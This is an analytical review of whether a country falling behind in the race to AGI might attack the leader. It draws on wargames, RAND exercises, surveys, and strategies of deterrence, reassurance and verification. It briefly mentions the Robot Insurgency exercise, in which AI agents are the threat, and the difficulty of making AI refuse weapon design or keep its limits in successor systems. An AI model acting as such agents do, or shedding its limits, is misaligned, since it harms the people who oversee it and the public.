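Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covered two years. The teams invested in research, negotiated, and took public or secret actions as they tried to build "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI or something as powerful. At least 39 of the games included players who worked on AI or AI governance, or were training to. Nearly half took place in Britain, and others were in the United States, elsewhere in Europe,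 in Singapore or online.

The three facilitators who ran the games described how often various things happened:

| Event | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few" games |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly to gain computing power | About a third of the most recent games |
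| Use of nuclear weapons | "A few" games |
| Agreement to slow down or build the AI together | Few games, usually with at least one team cheating |
| A team delayed using its finished AI because of an immediate safety concern | Never |

Players could attack the leader without military force. In the facilitators' example, China and Tencent launch a cyber operation to stop Alphabet's research or steal the result. American teams that were behind also attacked. Military force seldom mattered much until the end of a game, when one side was about to deploy its AI. If both governments left the companies alone, American companies tended to pull ahead, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China.

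Gruetzemacher and colleagues became much more worried about a direct military conflict as they ran the games. They think a country that is behind in the race to AGI would probably feel justified in attacking, unless a treaty already protected its independence from the winner.

The games are good evidence that informed people placed in this situation often think of attacking, but poor evidence of how often governments would attack. The facilitators filled in a report for only 17 of the 43 games, so "quite a few" can't be converted into a reliable percentage. They also designed the game, judged whether the players' actions succeeded, and wrote the paper. They deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, although they say real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to their forecasts.

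The rules may also encourage attacks. Teams can win partly by accumulating military or cyber power, and players know that the game ends soon after someone builds the most advanced AI. A real government would have to live with its decision for decades. Abraham and colleagues write that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma breaks down from the start if both players know which round is the last.

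### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and focus on one side's decisions. RAND ran 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Girven, one of the organisers, says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness".

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a race for AGI. The players advise the American president. They first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

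Players read the same reports but recommended different things. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

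This supports Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can actually do. Predd and colleagues also found that the players had trouble judging whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. A real president might have to make a decision before knowing either of these things.

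Six runs are too few to estimate how often a group would recommend an attack, even if the players thought exactly as real officials do. If 39 percent of all such groups would recommend one, a series of six runs would still produce no such recommendation about one time in twenty.

Most of the other published exercises concern different dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which the threat comes from AI agents instead of a rival state. Another *Infinite Potential* paper (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, senior officials face criminals who use AI for cyberattacks. Governments might behave very differently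 towards a rival state than towards criminals or a virus.

### Who plays China?

In Two Moonshots, all the players act as American officials, and the scenario sets China's moves. The exercise can therefore show how Americans might argue about a Chinese AGI programme, but not how China's leaders would respond to the Americans' decision.

In exercises with a Chinese team, the people playing it are usually not Chinese officials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that their players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. The players portrayed China as consistent and at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but this may reflect their own views more than how Beijing would act.

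A Taiwan crisis game at George Mason University had the same problem, because Americans played the Chinese team. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), that team backed down when people ran the American side. When an AI system ran it and seemed eager to avoid a confrontation, the Chinese team attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. The National Security Institute warns that the players may have assumed China would think as they did, so the game does not establish that restraint invites attack.

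CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of two US House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent's developers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. This makes the exercise rely less on American intuition about Beijing, but China carried out those operations when no country was about to have AGI, and its leaders might take far greater risks if one were.

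### Surveys and forecasts

A survey of experts could at least show how widely opinions differ on how likely one country is to attack another over AGI, but the surveys and polls that Roussel and colleagues cite are about other questions. Among more than 2,700 AI researchers, for instance, between 38 and 51 percent see at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

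In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would then gain a decisive strategic advantage. This estimate concerns how much a rival would have to fear, not how likely it is to attack. Delaney's other figures imply a 42 percent chance that China would significantly delay American AI by force or sabotage. All these figures are one person's judgement.

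A useful survey would have to specify the attacker, the action, the period and the situation. For example, respondents could estimate how likely China is to destroy part of an American data centre within a year of concluding that the United States is about to build AGI. Similar questions could cover covert sabotage and an American attack on China.

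## What could the leading country do to make an attack less likely?

A country that leads in AI can lower the risk of a preventive attack in three ways, as Mueller explains in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. It can make an attack likely to fail, make the consequences too severe for the attacker, or give its rival less reason to want one. A government would probably combine all three, but they can work against each other. For example, a country can't protect its AI programme as well as possible and also leave it exposed to reassure a nervous rival.

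### Making an attack fail

The leading country can shoot down missiles, hide its facilities, harden its buildings and software, and spread the work over enough sites that losing one doesn't matter. The United States has an advantage here because its AI industry is already large and varied. But most of the cost comes up front, and Mueller expects companies to resist measures that make them less efficient. Partial protection may also achieve little, since an attacker can choose the weakest point. If a company surrounds its data centres with air defences, a bribed employee could still steal its model.

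Good defences also don't deter attackers who lose almost nothing by trying. If each cyberattack has only a 2 percent chance of working, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a national strategy that relies heavily on protection. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, rather than bet on winning the race or try to slow it down. The aim is to avoid a disaster however the race turns out and to keep as many options open as possible.

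An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), praises the strategy but cautions that dispersing and duplicating facilities takes money and engineers away from research. It also warns that if AI improved itself very quickly, a country that got through the transition might still fall too far behind to catch up.

### Could hardening alarm a rival?

Mueller thinks most protective measures add little to a country's ability to attack, so they shouldn't frighten its rivals much. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that Beijing could interpret them as preparation for a bid for dominance. The nuclear comparison supports this objection. A hardened missile silo protects a country's ability to retaliate, which its rival can tolerate, but a hardened data centre might protect the project that the rival fears most.

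MAIM's supporters also worry that fortification could provoke an early attack, and the earlier example shows how. Nuclear war was a loss of 100 for China's leaders and American domination a loss of 60, and an attack had a 20 percent chance of causing a nuclear war and otherwise an even chance of success. Suppose China's leaders now see a 60 percent chance of domination and expect to know for certain in a year:

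| China's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Wait a year, then attack if domination is coming | 26 |
| Attack now | 34 |
| Wait, but lose the ability to attack | 36 |

The leading country has good reason to protect its AI facilities early, before a rival becomes frightened. China does better to wait if it can still attack next year, but to attack now if American hardening of those facilities will make an attack impossible by then. The same hardening would have been safe if the United States had finished it while China's leaders still put the chance of domination below about 56 percent.

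### Making an attack too costly

The American and Chinese militaries, including their nuclear forces, probably already deter each other from launching large missile strikes on data centres. Smaller attacks are harder to deter because a threat to start a war over them isn't believable. Threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's AI programme may not be enough, because a country that is behind might willingly sacrifice its own programme to destroy a better one.

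The leading country could announce exactly what would trigger retaliation. This makes the threat more believable, but it also tells the rival how far it can go without being punished. Mueller mentions that a country could place likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. MAIM's supporters recommend keeping such targets away from civilians, because they want a strike to kill as few people as possible.

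Covert attacks are the hardest to deter. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from sabotage and lose 30 if the victim retaliated. The threat of retaliation deters the attacker only if the chance of retaliation is above one in three. If the leading country has a 50 percent chance of identifying the attacker, and would then retaliate half the time, the chance is only 25 percent. If it could raise its chance of identifying the attacker to 80 percent, the chance of retaliation would rise to 40 percent, which is enough to deter the attack.

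Mueller supports better attribution without reservation. It would make punishment more likely without threatening anyone who wasn't planning an attack, and it could keep a government from retaliating against the wrong country. Some attacks will still escape detection, but Mueller notes that those small enough to hide may do less damage.

### Showing restraint

Protection and threats don't address a rival's reason for attacking. To do that, the leader could share its economic gains or try to convince the rival that it has little to fear. Patell and Guest study a form of reassurance they call restraint, in which the United States would show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They propose this for the United States' own sake, since a preventive war would be terrible for the country even if it won. The United States made a similar choice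 during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

Restraint mostly concerns what the government does, but private companies build American AI. Patell and Guest think this division matters less than it seems, because the government can buy what companies make and rivals may not distinguish companies from the government. They cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The Chinese researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

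A government can make a promise more believable by paying a cost that a less sincere government would avoid. Political scientists call this a costly signal, and Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

| Signal | Example | When the leader pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Promising in public to respect other countries' sovereignty | Later, if it breaks the promise |
| Sunk cost | Funding research on making AI obey rules | Now, whatever it does later |
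| Instalment cost | Continuing to fund that research every year | Later, whatever it does |
| Reducible cost | Depositing assets with a third country | Now, but it can recover them if it keeps the promise |

Sunk and instalment costs don't help much, because a government that secretly wants to dominate would accept them too. Suppose a preventive war would do the leader 20 units of harm, and dominance is worth 200 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 220, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to dominate. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too.

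Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because the leader loses more if it breaks its word. If the penalty for breaking its promise is above 200, even an aggressive government does better by keeping it, so the rival doesn't need to know whether the government is aggressive.

The first main difficulty is that the gains from dominance may be larger than any penalty for breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Foreign governments might be unable to punish a country that had become dominant. Patell and Guest think a ruined reputation would still harm the United States, but probably not enough to outweigh the gains. The leader could deposit assets abroad, but they would have the same drawbacks as collateral for payments to a rival.

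### Removing the ability to threaten others

The United States could also try to make itself unable to threaten others' survival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that can't design weapons capable of disarming another country, or AI that always refuses to. This would completely reassure a rival that believed it, but nobody knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Even a system that never designed weapons could make scientific discoveries that people then used to build them, or help create a successor without the same limits. Making every successor inherit the limits would be even harder, and could permanently lock in badly chosen rules or goals.

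Another idea is the active shield, a weapon that works only in defence. If it fires only after an enemy attacks, its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, or the enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A version that limits where a weapon can go would be easier to design, because the weapon would only have to detect its own location. Patell and Guest imagine an American missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. But the United States couldn't use such missiles to retaliate against a nuclear attack from China, so it would be unlikely to accept this limit on its most important weapons.

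The most drastic mechanism would automatically shut down important American systems, such as the power supply to military data centres, if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. However, an enemy could trigger the shutdown and disarm the United States by faking evidence of an American attack. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such measures today.

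### What the United States could do now

Some of Patell and Guest's other options need no new technology. American developers already publish model specifications, documents that describe how they want their AI to behave. These could require the AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has promised to do in the UN Charter. The government could make that rule hard to remove, limit who can use versions of the AI without it, and have auditors check any exceptions. Rivals could read the published rules, but they would have trouble confirming that the American military followed them.

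Congress could also require presidents to consult it before using force against another state. Presidents have often ordered limited strikes without its approval, and the Trump administration said it didn't need permission to bomb Iran in 2025. A new law would need to be worded to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill would not have covered such attacks, because it applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

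Covert action could be an easier way to exploit an AI advantage. A president can limit notice of it to eight senior members of Congress, and can sometimes delay that notice. Congress could set firm deadlines and require notice to more committees. The Defense Department could also stop using its most restrictive secrecy rules for weapons developed with AI, and declare that it would use those weapons only in response to aggression.

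Each of these changes would make a surprise attack somewhat harder to order. But announcing special rules for AI weapons could lead the rival to think the United States was about to have such weapons, which might frighten it more than the rules reassured it.

### What if the government changes its mind?

The second main difficulty is that a government's intentions can change with a new president or as the country nears dominance.

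In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that believes today's government is restrained will still attack if the chance of an aggressive government replacing it is greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate a chance of up to 20 percent. Suppose each new president has a 12 percent chance of being aggressive. The rival can accept the risk from one new president but not from two, because the chance that at least one of them is aggressive is about 23 percent.

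Regular diplomacy can help, although words alone prove little. Meetings such as those between Trump and Xi in 2026 give each government a chance to renew its assurances and notice when the other's attitude is changing. They can also show the leading country whether its rival believes its assurances. Assurances written into law last longer than a president's promises, but a later Congress can repeal them.

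### Why partial reassurance might be enough

The leader can make an attack less likely without winning a rival's complete trust. The rival's fear depends on the three beliefs described earlier: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, and that the leader would use it against the rival. Suppose the rival puts the chance of each at 60 percent, given the ones before it, and would attack if the chance of all three reached 20 percent. The combined chance is about 22 percent, so the rival attacks. If the leader can lower the rival's estimate of the last one to 50 percent, the combined chance falls to 18 percent and the rival waits.

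Reassurance is much harder if the rival is certain of the first two, because the leader would have to lower the last estimate from 60 percent to below 20 percent. Both calculations assume that an attack would certainly work. If it might fail, the rival would need a stronger reason to attack, so the leader would need to provide less reassurance.

Some evidence suggests that governments are this uncertain. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026) and found none who felt able to predict AI's effects with confidence. The interviews are weak evidence about Chinese leaders, however. IAPS expects China to watch American AI closely, but notes that doubts about large language models appear more common among influential people there than in the United States.

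The leading country's promise needs to hold only until the rival expects to catch up. But uncertainty about AI's effects could disappear quickly once AI was visibly transforming research or warfare, so measures that reassure the rival enough in 2026 might not do so later.

### Mazarr's alternative to MAIM

Mazarr combines reassurance with protection in a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other's progress and invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind.

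The last and most important element is resilience, in the AI industry and in society as a whole. Companies would disperse and protect their facilities, while governments strengthened power grids and other essential services and prepared people to cope without them. Each country would also keep enough ways to retaliate that its rival couldn't expect an attack to go unpunished. Mazarr argues that this is closer than MAIM to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither superpower could safely strike first.

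Mazarr admits that the promises not to attack would be weak on their own because the two countries trust each other so little. The strategy also depends on progress being gradual, as Mazarr expects, so that neither country faces a sudden defeat. Mazarr thinks resilience would absorb some of the shock if progress were sudden. But in a fast intelligence explosion, a country could fall far behind despite investing heavily, and better-protected power stations would do little to reassure it.

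### Could the two countries verify limits on AI?

If the leader agreed to limits that its rival could check, the rival would have less need to trust the leader's intentions. The rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knew about met the limits and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest think ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. Special hardware could limit what AI chips can do, but might take several years to develop. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* therefore recommends speeding up work on verification, so that governments will have the tools if they decide they want an agreement.

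In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control won't work for AI, even if states have the political will. Arms control is easier when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology, or when they can inspect the technology without learning much else. Inspecting a nuclear power plant, for example, reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But military and civilian AI can be nearly identical, and an inspection close enough to tell them apart might expose both military and commercial secrets.

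Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. They point to long-range missiles and space rockets, which looked alike in the early 1960s. The difference became obvious when the superpowers moved missiles into hardened underground silos while civilian rockets stayed above ground. A similar separation for AI might require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on different hardware, or record the reasons for their decisions in a form inspectors can read.

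Vaynman and Volpe describe an "AI cartel", a small group of leading countries and companies that would set rules and check that members followed them. Outsiders would have to accept the rules to get military AI from members. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing customers. Vaynman and Volpe note that American chemical companies supported a treaty banning chemical weapons partly because being left out could have cost them $600 million a year.

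The cartel might reduce suspicion about AI-enabled drones and missiles, but it would do less to reduce suspicion about AGI, because a general-purpose model without a military watermark could still help plan an attack. Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel depends on the first country with AGI not gaining an overwhelming advantage, because otherwise the temptation to cheat would be too strong. It would therefore work best when a rival had little reason to launch a preventive attack anyway. They also expect AI breakthroughs to be fairly visible, which is less convincing now that companies keep some of their strongest models private.

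### Would a large lead be safer?

A leading country that doubts it can reassure its rival might instead try to get so far ahead that an attack looks hopeless. The *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* from SCSP, an American think tank, urges the United States to dominate the competition for AGI with programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. The memo is about winning the race, but a large lead could also help prevent an attack. Much better AI might help the United States block cyberattacks, identify saboteurs and replace damaged equipment. A comfortable lead would also leave more time to work on safety and protection.

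The Soviet Union didn't attack the United States during the American nuclear monopoly, which offers some support for this view. But the Soviet Union could hope to end that monopoly by building its own bomb. A country that expected AGI to leave it permanently defenceless would have a stronger reason to attack.

A growing lead could also cancel the effect of reassurance. In the example with three beliefs, the leader lowered its rival's estimate of the danger to 18 percent by appearing less aggressive. If the lead then grew, and the rival put the chance of the leader gaining a decisive advantage at 90 percent instead of 60, its estimate of the danger would rise to 27 percent and it would attack. Better defences might prevent this, but only if they were ready in time. The danger would be greatest while the rival could see the lead growing and its own weapons still worked.

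The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that trying to speed up AI development while denying China chips could weaken the United States in the long run. RAND suggests that resilience might help countries that don't win the initial race do better later.

The United States could stay ahead without trying to dominate, which is close to what Mazarr recommends. If it pursued overwhelming superiority, it would find it much harder to reassure China, which could see the data centres, chip controls and military contracts.
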